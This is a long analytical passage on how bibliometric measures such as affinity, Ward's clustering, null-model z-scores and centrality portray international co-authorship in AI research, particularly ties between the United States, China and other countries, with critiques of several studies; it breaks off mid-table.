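How close China appears to other countries depends on whether the calculation uses all of a country's publications or only its international ones. Hladchenko (2026), in *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states*, used RIC to compare EU countries' partners across all fields and found that both older and newer member states had their weakest ties with China. The calculation used each country's total publications, so China's many domestic papers would lower its score with every partner. Using only international papers would probably show a smaller gap.

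RIC or the probabilistic index, preferably calculated from international papers, seems better for finding out whether two countries favour each other. Affinity is easier to interpret as a share of combined output, but differences in affinity partly reflect size.

### Geographic, economic, cultural and academic distance

Co-authorship distance is based on the papers that researchers in two countries write together, so countries on opposite sides of the world can be closer by this measure than neighbours. Geographic distance, income gaps and cultural differences may explain why some countries share fewer papers than others.

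*Internationalizing AI* (Tang, Li and Ma, 2021, Scientometrics) tested these reasons for AI. The study used 1,294,644 papers with more than one author, published from 1950 to 2019, from Microsoft Academic Graph. Only 15.7% were international, although the rate rose from 4.8% in 1978 to 11.3% in 2006 and 22.8% in 2019. The study measured collaboration between two countries with the Jaccard index, the same ratio as Okamura's affinity.

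More than half of all country pairs had an affinity of zero, so the regression uses a model designed for shares with many zeros. In the table of results, a negative coefficient means that countries further apart on that measure have a lower affinity.

| Factor | How Tang and colleagues measured it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic distance | Kilometres between the central points of each country's research institutions | −0.399 |
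| Economic distance | Difference in the logarithm of GDP per person | −1.618 |
| Cultural distance | Differences on six indexes, such as individualism and attitudes to power | None significant |
| Academic distance: output | Difference in AI papers per institution | −0.975 |
| Academic distance: influence | Difference in citations per AI paper | −0.720 |
| Academic distance: conferences | Difference in conferences hosted per institution | −0.265 |
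| Industrial distance | Difference in the share of AI papers with a company author | +1.357 |
| English | Whether neither, one or both countries have English as a main or official language | +0.127 |
| United States | Whether it is one of the pair | +0.513 |
| China | Whether it is one of the pair | +0.617 |

Each distance runs from 0 to 1, so its coefficient compares the most distant pair with the closest. Among pairs that share any papers, and if the model has the usual logit form, moving from the closest to the most distant lowers affinity by about 80% for economic distance and by a third for geographic distance. The model explains little of the variation between pairs, with a pseudo R² of 0.132, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

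The economic result may partly reflect the ceiling on affinity. A rich country with many AI papers and a poor one with few can't have a high affinity, however much their researchers want to work together. The model includes papers per institution but not each country's total, so it can't separate this effect from a real barrier between rich and poor countries.

The positive effect of industrial distance is more surprising, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for most of the other effects. Tang and colleagues suggest that it arises because companies in one country and universities in another have complementary resources. They again located institutions by the coordinates in Microsoft Academic Graph, so they counted Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as American, which may also contribute to the effect.

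The United States and China were added to the model after graphs of collaboration against distance showed bumps, some of which shrank or vanished when one of the two countries was left out. The paper concludes from the positive coefficients that the participation of the United States and China has promoted international collaboration in AI.

Country size could produce much the same result. The coefficients imply that a pair's affinity is about 1.7 times as high if it includes the United States and 1.9 times as high if it includes China. In the invented world of a million papers, chance alone would give a country with 20,000 papers an affinity of 0.010 with a partner of the same size and 0.017 with a partner five times as large, which is also a ratio of 1.7, even though the larger country has no special role. A regression on the probabilistic index or RIC would test the conclusion better.

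Tang and colleagues also found that the average geographic distance between international co-authors grew from about 6,000 kilometres in 1950 to 8,000 in 2019, and that the average economic distance grew too. They infer that researchers were seeking partners unlike themselves. This seems doubtful, because similar countries collaborate more in the regression. A growing number of US–China papers would raise both averages even if researchers' preferences stayed the same.

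## How hierarchical clustering groups countries in AI research

Thirty countries have 435 distances between them, too many to compare by eye. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (Kitajima and Okamura, 2023) drew the distances for only four parties, placing the United States, China, Japan and a combined EU and UK at the corners of a tetrahedron, with edges based on co-authorship distance across all fields. The tetrahedron shrank between 1970 and 2021 as the four parties worked together more. A similar figure for 30 countries could need up to 29 dimensions, so Okamura used hierarchical clustering instead. This method joins the closest countries first, then joins the resulting groups until one group is left.

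### Okamura's procedure

Okamura divided the years 1971–2020 into four periods, the first 20 years long and the others ten. For each period, he took the 30 countries with the most AI works and calculated the co-authorship distance between each pair. Each period's results form a 30-by-30 table called a distance matrix.

He then applied Ward's method, which Joe Ward published in 1963, using the statistics program R. Each country starts as its own group. At each step, the program merges the two groups whose merger least increases the sum of the squared distances between the countries and the centres of their groups. It then calculates the distance from the new group to each of the others and repeats the process until, after 29 merges, one group is left.

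The program never separates groups it has joined, even if a later step makes the choice look poor. Murtagh and Legendre (2011) explain in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* that only an exponentially long search could guarantee the best grouping, so in practice analysts accept a good one.

The output is a dendrogram, a tree diagram that shows the order in which countries or groups join and the level of each join, called the coupling height. Okamura interprets a greater coupling height as a greater distance. He drew his dendrograms as circles, with the countries on the rim and later joins closer to the centre.

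Okamura turned each tree into clusters by cutting it at a coupling height of 1.005, the same for every field and period. Countries that join below the cut belong to the same cluster, so the number of clusters is one more than the number of joins at or above the cut.

### How a height can exceed 1

A cut at 1.005 can separate groups of countries even though no co-authorship distance can exceed 1. For example, suppose that countries W and X are 0.8 apart, Y and Z are also 0.8 apart, and all other pairs are 1 apart because they share no papers.

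When two groups P and Q join, the program needs the distance from their union to each other group R. If the three groups contain p, q and r countries, the version of Ward's method that Okamura used (called ward.D2 in R) calculates it as follows:

d(PQ,R)² = [(p + r) × d(P,R)² + (q + r) × d(Q,R)² − r × d(P,Q)²] / (p + q + r)

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| W and X join | Original distance | 0.8 |
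| New distance from WX to Y, and to Z | √[(2 × 1 + 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.64) / 3] = √1.12 | 1.06 |
| Y and Z join | Original distance | 0.8 |
| WX and YZ join | √[(3 × 1.12 + 3 × 1.12 − 2 × 0.64) / 4] = √1.36 | 1.17 |

The two pairs join at a height greater than any of the original distances because the formula subtracts the distances within each pair. The closer W is to X, and Y is to Z, the greater this height.

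If none of the 30 countries shared any papers, all the distances between them would be 1, and every joining would have a height of 1. A cut at 1.005 would then put all 30 in a single cluster, although none of them had ever worked together. The number of clusters therefore depends on the contrast between ties inside groups and ties across them, and doesn't measure how isolated countries are.

Group size also matters. In the next table, two countries have an affinity of 0.03 if they are in the same group and 0.01 if they are in different groups. These values are plausible for AI, where the affinity between the United States and China is about 0.035, based on the National Science Board's counts.

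| Countries in each of the two groups | Height at which the groups join |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 1.010 |
| 5 | 1.066 |
| 10 | 1.155 |

The affinity between the groups is the same in every row, but the height rises from below the cut to well above it. Okamura's interpretation of height as distance is therefore most reliable for the first few merges, which join single countries. Higher in the tree, a large coupling height may only reflect how large and close-knit the groups are.

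### The AI groups since 1971

The table gives the number of AI clusters Okamura found in each period and lists the labels on either side of China and the UK on the rim of each AI tree.

| Period | Clusters | Joinings at or above 1.005 | China's neighbours on the rim | The UK's neighbours on the rim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1990 | 4 | 3 | Australia, Taiwan | Canada, Australia |
| 1991–2000 | 4 | 3 | Italy, Australia | Belgium, Germany |
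| 2001–2010 | 5 | 4 | South Korea, United States | Belgium, Germany |
| 2011–2020 | 7 | 6 | United States, Canada | Switzerland, Germany |

The order of the country labels on a clustering tree is weak evidence of which countries group together. Countries in the same branch always appear side by side, so countries separated by others can't form a branch on their own. But neighbouring countries don't necessarily form a branch, because the two sides of any join can swap places without changing the tree.

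Okamura reports that, since the start of this century, the UK and Germany have been the first pair to join, both in AI and in other fields. France, Italy, Switzerland and Spain then attach to them, while Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden tend to form a second European group. He describes these as general patterns, and AI fits them better in the 2010s than in the 2000s. In the AI tree for 2011–2020, eleven European countries appear consecutively, from Spain to Denmark. In the tree for 2001–2010, Spain is between Canada and Mexico, with Brazil and Portugal next along the rim. Sweden and Denmark are also far from Belgium and the Netherlands, so those four can't have formed their own branch in that decade.

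Okamura also writes that in many fields the UK was closer to the United States, Canada and Japan in the last century than to the rest of Europe. In AI, this seems to fit only the earliest period, 1971–1990, when the UK is near the United States and Canada. Even then, Japan is between South Korea and India. By 1991–2000 the UK is next to Germany.

More collaboration can by itself increase the number of clusters, so the rise from four to seven does not necessarily mean that AI research split into more blocs. For example, two pairs of countries with an affinity of 0.012 within each pair and 0.004 between countries in different pairs join at 1.004, just below the cut, and count as one cluster. If every affinity doubles, the pairs join at 1.008, above the cut, and count as two clusters, although each country still divides its joint papers among the others in the same proportions.

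The countries in the AI tree also changed between 1971–1990 and 2011–2020. Portugal, Turkey, Iran, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Mexico replaced Norway, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Czechia, South Africa and New Zealand. Some of the extra clusters could come from the added countries.

Okamura puts little weight on the number of clusters, which he says depends strongly on where the tree is cut. He prefers the distribution of coupling heights, which he summarises by averaging −ln(h₀ − h), where h is a height and h₀ is a constant slightly greater than the largest h. He gives h₀ as 1, but each of his four AI trees has at least three heights above 1, where the formula is undefined. He may have used a slightly larger constant in practice.

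### Other cuts and other trees

Small changes to the cut can change the number of clusters because the distances between countries in AI are all close to 1. The two groups of two in the earlier table, with affinities of 0.03 and 0.01, join at 1.0096, so they are separate clusters with a cut at 1.005 and a single cluster with a cut at 1.010. Okamura published his data, so other researchers can count the clusters at several cuts. Groups that stay together across a range of cuts would deserve more confidence than the totals of four, four, five and seven.

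A different linkage, the rule for measuring distance between groups, can change the tree itself. Average linkage uses the mean distance between the members of two groups, so no height in the tree can exceed the largest original distance. A cut at 1.005 would therefore always produce one cluster.

The two rules can also give a country different partners. Suppose five countries have affinities of 0.03 with each other. A sixth has an affinity of 0.02 with each of the five and 0.015 with a seventh, which has weaker affinities with the five.

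| Rule | Height if the sixth country joins the five | Height if it joins the seventh | What happens first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average linkage | 0.980 | 0.985 | It joins the five |
| Ward's method | 0.987 | 0.985 | It joins the seventh |

Under Ward's method, the sixth country joins a partner outside the five, even though it is closer to each of the five. The five already form a compact group, and adding an outsider would greatly increase its spread. Similarly, if European countries form compact groups early, the method could join the United States and China in the AI tree even if one of them has closer ties with several European countries.

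The version of Ward's method matters less. R's older option, now called ward.D, needs squared distances as input, while ward.D2 squares them itself. Murtagh and Legendre warn that giving ward.D unsquared distances can produce a very different tree. For AI research, the two trees should be nearly identical. When an affinity A is small, the squared distance is about 1 − 2A, so squaring roughly doubles all the differences between distances and keeps their order. For example, two pairs of countries with affinities of 0.03 within each pair and 0.01 between the pairs join at a height of 1.0100 under ward.D and 1.0096 under ward.D2.

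### Whether the distances fit in space

Ward's method treats countries as points in ordinary (Euclidean) space, so it needs distances that some arrangement of points can reproduce exactly. Okamura states that his distance matrix has this property and describes how to calculate the coordinates. His calculation takes the square roots of eigenvalues derived from the matrix, so it works only if none of them is negative, which the triangle inequality doesn't guarantee.

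Four countries with three papers between them are enough to break the rule:

- Y has two papers, one shared with X and one shared with Z.
- X and Z have no other papers.
- W has one paper, which it wrote alone.

X and Z are each 0.5 from Y and 1 from each other, so Y must lie halfway between them. W is 1 from both X and Z, which would put it about 0.87 from Y. But W and Y share no papers, so their co-authorship distance is 1, and no arrangement of points fits all these distances.

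Large AI producers are much less likely to cause this problem, because their distances are all close to 1. The distances are certain to fit if each country's affinities with the other 29 add up to 0.5 or less, an average of about 0.017 each. This average is half the affinity of the United States and China, and most pairs are probably weaker. Okamura's claim is therefore probably true of his AI matrices, although it is false as a general rule about co-authorship distances.

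His concern about the triangle inequality matters less than it might seem. Murtagh and Legendre point out that distances between groups in Ward's method don't obey the inequality, even if the original distances do.

### China's move away from Asia

Okamura writes that in many fields China moved from an Asian circle into the group of top producers. He doesn't single out AI, but the order of the labels on the rim is compatible with such a move. In the 1990s China is beside Australia, with Singapore and Japan next along the rim, but in the 2010s it is between the United States and Canada. The earlier group was only loosely Asian, since Taiwan, South Korea and India were elsewhere on the rim.

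Growth could explain much of this, because the maximum possible affinity between a small country and a large one is low. The next table uses Hung's shares of world AI publications to test this idea. It assumes that China always shares 30% as many papers with the United States as expected by chance, and 45% as many with Japan, so its preference for Japan is always 1.5 times its preference for the United States.

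| Year | China's share | US share | Japan's share | China–US affinity | China–Japan affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.9% | 27.6% | 8.9% | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 2010 | 28.7% | 14.9% | 5.7% | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| 2020 | 20.6% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 0.030 | 0.014 |

China begins slightly closer to Japan and ends more than twice as close to the United States, although its preferences never change. Japan's falling share contributes to this, but China would still have ended closer to the United States, at 0.037 against 0.029, if the United States and Japan had kept their shares from 2000 while China grew to 20.6%.

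The exercise shows that growth alone could have caused the move, but because the two percentages are invented, it can't show how much of the actual move came from growth. The move is good evidence that China became a large producer with many American co-authors, but weak evidence that Chinese researchers turned away from Asian partners. Grouping the countries by a measure that adjusts for size would better test whether they did.

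### Universities and institutes

Okamura's Atlas applies the same procedure to the 50 institutions with the most AI works in each period. China has 16 of the 50 in the tree for 2001–2010 and 19 in the tree for 2011–2020. The 16 include two universities in Hong Kong, which the Atlas labels as Chinese.

Location seems to matter a great deal for institutions. In the tree for 1991–2000, MIT, Harvard and Boston University are next to each other, as are Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh, which are in the same city. In the 2001–2010 tree, all 16 Chinese institutions appear consecutively. The 19 in the next decade's tree don't, so there can't be a branch that contains all of them and no other institutions.

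The Atlas also counts the pairs of top-50 institutions that share at least five AI papers. Pairs with one American and one Chinese member rose from 87 in 2001–2010 to 284 in 2011–2020, out of a possible 304 in each decade. The maximum stayed the same because the top 50 included 19 American and 16 Chinese institutions in the first decade, and 16 American and 19 Chinese in the second.

Five papers in ten years is a low threshold for institutions that each published more than 12,000, so meeting it is little evidence of a strong tie. The counts may also contain errors. The Atlas appears to list 190 pairs within China for 2011–2020, but 19 institutions can form only 171.

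### Communities in all fields

Community detection is another way to find groups, and it adjusts for the size of each country. It compares the number of ties between two countries with the number expected if every country kept its total number of ties but chose partners at random. That expected number is the product of the two countries' totals divided by twice the number of ties in the network. An algorithm then searches for the grouping that has the most ties within groups beyond the number expected. A setting called the resolution controls whether the result tends towards a few large groups or many small ones.

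In Scopus papers from all fields between 1970 and 2018, communities of countries often followed colonial or other historical ties before 2000 and increasingly followed geography afterwards. Europe held together as a block from 1995, and the match between communities and continents improved most between 1990 and 2010. These results don't cover AI separately, but they agree with the run of European countries in Okamura's AI tree for the 2010s.

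China is an exception to the regional pattern. The data for 2015–2018 divide into four broad communities: Europe with Latin America, North America with China, Australia with nearby countries, and the rest of the world. China's grouping with the United States therefore doesn't depend on the Jaccard index or Ward's method.

The measured strength of ties between countries may still depend partly on the countries' size. The random model allows a country to form ties with itself, which data on international papers exclude. If the United States had 20% of all ties, the model would assign a fifth of American ties to other American partners and so predict too few with other countries. The error is greatest for two large countries, whose ties look stronger than they are.

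Asian countries also collaborated more with each other over the same half-century. On a map of the ties that exceed the expected number, China stays fairly close to its Asian neighbours, even in the years when community detection groups it with North America.

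## Ties stronger or weaker than chance: the two poles

Kitajima and Okamura found that, across all fields, the co-authorship distance between the United States and China shrank for decades and began to grow only in recent years. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) used the same database, OpenAlex, in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* and concluded that in AI the two countries have been moving apart since the 2000s.

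Both results can be right because they use different baselines. Okamura's affinity compares the number of papers two countries write together with the number they publish. Gallo and colleagues compared it with the number expected if each country collaborated as much as it actually does, but with random partners. The number of US–China papers can grow faster than the two countries' output but more slowly than expected by chance.

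### How the comparison works

Gallo and colleagues collected 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1,239,696 other papers, dated up to 2023, that cite them. For each year, they built a collaboration network, which weights the link between two countries by the number of papers they share, and a citation network, which weights it by the number of times one country's papers cite the other's.

France's ties with Italy and Tunisia show why raw counts mislead. In 2021, France shared 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's collaborations, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's.

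To find out which ties are unusually strong, they used a null model, a set of random networks that keep some features of the real one. Theirs keeps each country's number of partner countries and its total number of ties, and is otherwise as random as possible (in technical terms, it has maximum entropy). They generated 500 random networks for each year and calculated a z-score for each pair of countries:

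z = (observed number − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

A positive z-score means that two countries share more papers than chance predicts, and a negative one means that they share fewer.

The number of partners matters because many countries concentrate their ties on a few others. In *Enhanced reconstruction of weighted networks from strengths and degrees*, Mastrandrea, Squartini and colleagues (2013) used twelve real networks, including food webs and world trade, to test a model that keeps only each node's total tie strength. The model spread ties far too thinly, often linking almost every node to every other. Keeping each node's number of partners as well produced much more realistic networks.

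Bibliometricians have compared observed with expected ties since at least the 1990s. *An empirical review of the different variants of the Probabilistic Affinity Index* (2020) distinguishes indices that measure how strong a tie is relative to chance from Yamashita and Okubo's probabilistic partnership index, which measures how rare such a tie would be in random data. A z-score is meant to measure rarity, but in this study it behaves much more like a ratio, for reasons that affect how to read the results.

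### Why affinity and expectation disagree

The table shows two invented countries, X and Y, as Y grows from a small producer into a large one. The expected number of shared papers is the product of the two countries' ties divided by the sum of all countries' ties, as in community detection. This formula is simpler than the null model but works on the same principle.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
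| Papers from X | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Papers from Y | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| International ties of X | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| International ties of Y | 100 | 5,000 |
| Ties of all countries added together | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Shared papers expected | 10 | 625 |
| Shared papers observed | 9 | 400 |
| Affinity | 0.0015 | 0.0101 |
| Observed as a share of expected | 90% | 64% |

Affinity rises almost sevenfold because shared papers increase 44-fold, much faster than the two countries' combined output. The tie still falls further below expectation because the expected number of shared papers increases more than 60-fold. That number depends on the product of the two countries' ties, and Y's ties have grown 50-fold.

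Domestic papers also affect the two measures differently. If Y published another 20,000 papers without foreign co-authors in year two, the affinity would fall to 0.0067, but the expected number would stay at 625. China's many domestic papers therefore don't affect its z-scores.

The US and China have shared more AI papers than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number has kept growing. According to Gallo and colleagues, however, the average for this pair in the random networks was higher and grew faster.

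### The map for 2017–2021

Gallo and colleagues mapped the ties whose z-scores averaged above 2 from 2017 to 2021, which they call significant. The United States has 46 such partners, spread across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China has 17, mostly neighbours or countries with strong historical connections to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. Hong Kong is one of the 17, so merging it with the mainland would reduce the number. The US–China tie is not significant.

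The map also has tight clusters in South America, the Balkans, the Arab countries and the former Soviet Union. This fits the National Science Board's size-adjusted index for AI, in which 1 is the baseline. The index is 30.42 between Slovakia and Czechia, 15.79 between Serbia and Hungary, and 15.03 between the United Arab Emirates and Jordan.

Gallo and colleagues, who include the United Kingdom in the EU, conclude that European AI research lacks internal integration. The EU's largest producers, such as the UK, Germany, France and Italy, have significant ties with smaller neighbours but not with each other.

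That conclusion is probably too strong, because the threshold is higher than it sounds. *Unbiased sampling of network ensembles* (Squartini, Mastrandrea and Garlaschelli, 2014) describes how this kind of model generates the weight of a tie. A first random draw determines whether two countries share any papers. If they do, the program keeps adding papers, each with the same fixed probability, until a draw fails. The number of shared papers roughly follows a geometric distribution, which has a standard deviation about as large as its average.

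A z-score of 2 therefore requires about three times as many joint papers as chance predicts, at least for pairs expected to share dozens. X and Y would need 1,874 joint papers in year two to appear on the map, although chance predicts 625. France and Germany could collaborate twice as much as expected and still look unconnected on the map.

Other evidence suggests that European ties are fairly normal. *OpenAlex2Pajek* (2025), which covers all fields in 2023, found that West European countries collaborated with each other about as much as expected. In AI, Ellis reports that the EU has strong internal collaboration and weaker collaboration beyond its borders. Ties at the expected level would not appear on the map, but their absence would hardly indicate a lack of integration.

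### How far a tie can fall below chance

The geometric distribution causes a bigger problem for weak ties. If the standard deviation is about as large as the average, a pair with no joint papers has a z-score of about −1, so weak ties can only score between about −1 and 0, while strong ties can score far above 0.

In year two, X and Y share 400 papers, 225 fewer than the expected average of 625, but their z-score is only −0.36. They would share 400 papers or fewer in about 47% of the random networks, so the shortfall is unremarkable by the main model's standard.

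Part of the large spread arises because the model matches each country's total number of ties only on average. A country with 5,000 ties could have 3,000 in one random network and 8,000 in another. Its ties with each partner rise and fall with that total, which widens the spread for every pair.

Gallo and colleagues tried to remove this effect. For each pair of countries, they ran a regression across the 500 random networks to predict the number of shared papers from the two countries' totals and the square root of their product. They compared the real tie with the variation the regression left unexplained. Because this variation is smaller, a shortfall can produce a score well below −1.

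They report that the gap between the United States and China is more significant after this correction and still widens over time. The correction matters because the main z-scores can show that US–China papers are falling further behind the average, but not that the shortfall is larger than random variation would explain.

A second check keeps each country's total number of ties exactly the same. Starting from the real network, a program repeatedly picks two ties at random, say A–B and C–D, and swaps partners to make A–D and C–B, until the partners are random. Gallo and colleagues generated 1,000 such networks per year and again found the United States and China moving apart.

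### Which countries moved towards which pole

Gallo and colleagues call the United States and China the two poles of AI research. They tracked how other countries' ties with each pole changed from 2000 to 2021 by plotting each country-pole pair's z-score for collaboration against its z-score for citations. They smoothed the paths over five-year windows and sorted them by shape into four groups. Both scores rise in one group, which they call convergence, and both fall in another, which they call divergence. The other two groups are mixed.

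Among the 30 countries with the most AI papers, the UK and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved towards both, which makes them bridge countries. Several others, including Australia, Brazil, Russia and Spain, moved towards China but showed no clear trend in their ties with the United States.

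Some of these results depend on the model.

| Country | Main model | Variance-corrected model | Partner swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Germany | Towards the US, away from China | Same | Same |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Towards China, away from the US | Same | Same |
| France, Israel, Netherlands | Towards both | Same | Towards only one |
| Canada, Italy, Japan | Towards both | Same | Towards neither |
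| Australia | Towards China | Towards both | Towards neither |
| Spain | Towards China | Same | Towards neither |

The bridge countries are the least secure finding. Partner swapping produces no bridge countries, and it moves Hong Kong from China's side to the United States' side. Singapore's result is unclear because a figure caption lists it among the countries moving away from the United States, but the text does not. The caption also lists four bridge countries, although the text says there are none, so the caption may have been copied from the previous model's figure.

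Gallo and colleagues trust partner swapping less than the main model, with some reason. To avoid bias, the program accepts a swap with probability one divided by the product of the two ties' weights. For ties of 500 and 400 papers, that is one in 200,000. So the heaviest ties may barely change, and nobody knows how many attempts would be enough. Still, a label that disappears under one of three methods needs more support than the labels for Germany or India.

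The classification of Australia and Spain changes even within the main analysis. Comparing their scores in 2000 and 2021 shows them moving towards both poles, but sorting by shape places them with China alone.

The sorting also hides the size of the trends, because Gallo and colleagues rescaled each path to run from −1 to 1 before comparing them. A pair whose z-score rose from 0.1 to 0.2 would then have the same shape as one that rose from 0 to 5. They partly restored this information by measuring how far each converging pair moved in total and labelling it slow, moderately fast or fast. A country can therefore count as a bridge based on two slow trends.

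The direction of a trend also does not show how strong a tie is. India's tie with the United States weakened dramatically but was still significant in 2017–2021. A country could also move towards both poles while still sharing fewer papers with each than expected.

### Growth as an alternative explanation

The null model has a further property that could produce much of this pattern even if researchers' preferences never changed. When two countries share any papers, the average number in the random networks is

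1 / (1 − y₁ × y₂)

where each country's y depends mainly on its total ties and is close to 1 for the largest collaborators. If both values are 0.998, the average is 250 papers. If one of them is 0.88, the average can't be much above 8, however large the partner is. The model therefore assigns few papers to a tie between a large and a small country, and a great many to a tie between two large ones.

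An invented network of 22 countries, in which every pair shares some papers, illustrates the effect. Two countries have 500 ties each, and the other 20, including China, have 100 each. China then grows to 500 ties. The countries are neutral throughout, meaning that the number of papers a pair shares depends only on the two countries' sizes.

| China's tie with | Stage | Papers under neutrality | Average in the null model | z-score |
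|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large country | Before growth | 19 | 8 | +1.4 |
| A large country | After growth | 95 | 176 | −0.5 |
| A small country | Before growth | 3 | 4 | −0.3 |
| A small country | After growth | 16 | 8 | +1.2 |

China appears to move away from the large country and towards the small one, even though nobody has changed their mind about whom to work with. Gallo and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the United States, the UK and Germany moved away from China while many countries with less AI research moved towards it.

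Changes in other countries' size would similarly affect their ties with the United States. By Hung's count, India's share of the world's AI publications rose sharply between 2000 and 2020, while the UK's fell by about half. If their ties followed the same course, the model would tend to show India moving away from the United States and the UK moving towards it. It would also tend to show Europe's large producers with strong ties to small neighbours and weak ties to each other.

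Neither alternative method is likely to remove this effect. The variance correction changes the spread but not the average. Partner swapping, if it ran long enough, would make every network with the same totals equally likely, which is also the principle behind the main model.

The real network has countries of many sizes and many pairs that share no papers, so the effect could be weaker there than in the invented network. It would be easy to measure by giving neutral ties to countries with the real totals, running the same analysis, and seeing which groups appear.

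The contrast between 46 and 17 significant partners is safer to rely on, because China and the United States have similar numbers of international collaborations and the model should therefore treat them alike.

### A simpler index

The National Science Board's *Publications Output* contains an index that lacks this property. It divides a partner's share of US international articles by its share of all international articles, so 1.00 means the tie is neutral. The index covers all fields, not just AI.

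| Partner of the US | Index, 2003 | Index, 2022 | Trend with the US in AI (Gallo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.14 | 1.32 | Towards |
| Japan | 0.92 | 0.97 | Towards |
| Netherlands | 0.66 | 0.91 | Towards |
| Germany | 0.68 | 0.87 | Towards |
| UK | 0.69 | 0.84 | Towards |
| Italy | 0.71 | 0.83 | Towards |
| France | 0.58 | 0.80 | Towards |
| South Korea | 1.27 | 1.13 | Away |
| India | 0.86 | 0.73 | Away |
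| China | 0.84 | 1.00 | Away |

Nine of the ten trends agree despite differences in field, database and method. This is good evidence that the shifts in other countries' ties with the United States are real and not due to growth alone. It also suggests that the shifts aren't limited to AI.

China is the exception. Across all fields, its tie with the United States rose from below neutral to exactly neutral. AI may have developed differently from the rest of science, or the null model could explain the difference, since two large countries with a neutral tie still have a negative z-score in the invented network. Calculating the Board's index for AI year by year would help decide between these explanations. For now, the claim that the United States and China have been diverging in AI since the 2000s seems less certain than Gallo and colleagues suggest.

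The index doesn't test other countries' ties with China, because the Board reports it only for partners of the United States.

### Singapore and its neighbours

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, publishes counts of joint AI papers that allow a partial check on the Chinese side. RVO (2026), the Dutch government's enterprise agency, describes ETO's collection as more than 270 million articles from sources including Web of Science, arXiv and Semantic Scholar, with duplicates removed. Many of these papers are also in OpenAlex, which Gallo and colleagues used, so ETO's counts are not an independent check on their data.

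ETO's *Singapore's AI research collaboration with China more than doubled* found that joint papers rose by about 120% between 2016 and 2021. Singapore had written over 10,000 AI articles with China since 2010, almost twice as many as with the United States. Its collaboration with the United States seemed to level off around 2020. This pattern is consistent with Singapore moving towards China and away from the United States.

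A follow-up, ETO's *Singapore's no exception*, extended the comparison to four nearby places.

| Place | Trend in the main model | Joint AI papers, 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Towards China, away from the US | More with China throughout |
| South Korea | Towards China, away from the US | More with the US throughout |
| Taiwan | Towards China, away from the US | More with the US throughout |
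| Japan | Towards both | China overtook the US |
| Australia | Towards China | China overtook the US |

In South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Singapore and Japan, joint papers with China grew faster than joint papers with the United States. Growth with China was fastest in the first three, and slightly slower in Japan than in Singapore.

The counts match the direction of the trends towards China, but the labels could easily mislead. South Korea and Taiwan moved "away" from the United States but still wrote more AI papers with American researchers than with mainland Chinese ones. Japan is labelled a bridge country, yet it is the only one of the three for which China overtook the United States as the larger partner.

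Raw counts also can't show that these places favour China more than before. If China's international AI papers grew by 120% over the same five years, Singapore's ties with China merely kept pace. ETO's figures show that ties grew, but they don't adjust for the overall growth in China's international papers.

### After 2021

Gallo and colleagues' collaboration data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and much of the recent growth in AI research. The nearest check on later ties between China and third countries is *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). It extends to 2024 and uses more than 7 million papers, but covers 74 critical technologies rather than AI alone. ASPI's measure resembles Salton's cosine but gives less weight to papers that also involve other countries.

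By this measure, Italy's ties with China have strengthened steadily since the early 2010s, which fits its role as a bridge to China. Saudi Arabia rose from 46th among China's partners in 2005 to eighth in 2024. Russia's ties with China recovered from the late 2010s onward, after an earlier decline.

The UK's ties with China levelled off only from 2021, whereas Gallo and colleagues found the UK moving away from China over the whole period since 2000. The two measures differ here as affinity and expectation do for the United States and China. ASPI compares joint papers with output, while the null model compares them with an average that rose rapidly as China's international ties grew.

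Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases. They describe 2017–2021 as the peak of collaboration, despite growing political strain, and 2022–2025 as "strategic bifurcation". If they are right, the map with 46 American and 17 Chinese partners shows the network just before a further split. They recommend supporting bridge nations, but the countries that Gallo and colleagues identified as bridges may no longer be the right ones to support.

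## Centrality and leadership: producing most, connecting most, leading most

Gallo and colleagues call a country a bridge because of its growing ties with both poles, but network analysts more often use the word for a country that links others with no direct tie between them. Linking countries in this second way is one of several kinds of centrality. China produces the most AI papers, but how central it is depends greatly on the measure.

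### Three kinds of centrality

The simplest measure of a country's centrality is its degree, the number of partners it has. Betweenness is the share of the shortest routes between other countries that pass through it. Eigenvector centrality gives each country a score proportional to the sum of its partners' scores, so a tie with a well-connected country raises its score more than a tie with a poorly connected one.

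| Country | Papers | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| B | 8,000 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| C | 30,000 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| D | 5,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| E | 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |

A publishes ten times as many papers as D, and each has two partners. Every route to E passes through D, but the other countries can reach one another without A because A's partners work with each other. A has the higher eigenvector score because its partners are better connected than D's.

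China was in a similar position to A early this century. *‘All things are in flux’* cites a Web of Science analysis of all fields from 2000 to 2015, in which China published more than any country except the United States but was less central than the Netherlands. China rose from fourteenth place in the early 2000s to seventh in 2011–2015 by spread of connections, and was fifth in the later period on a measure that also reflects how well connected its partners are, mainly because of its ties with the United States.

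### How a broker can lose its position and keep its partners

If A and D start co-authoring papers, C loses most of its betweenness, though it keeps all its partners and papers. If B and D then do the same, C's betweenness falls to zero.

| | Original network | After A–D | After A–D and B–D |
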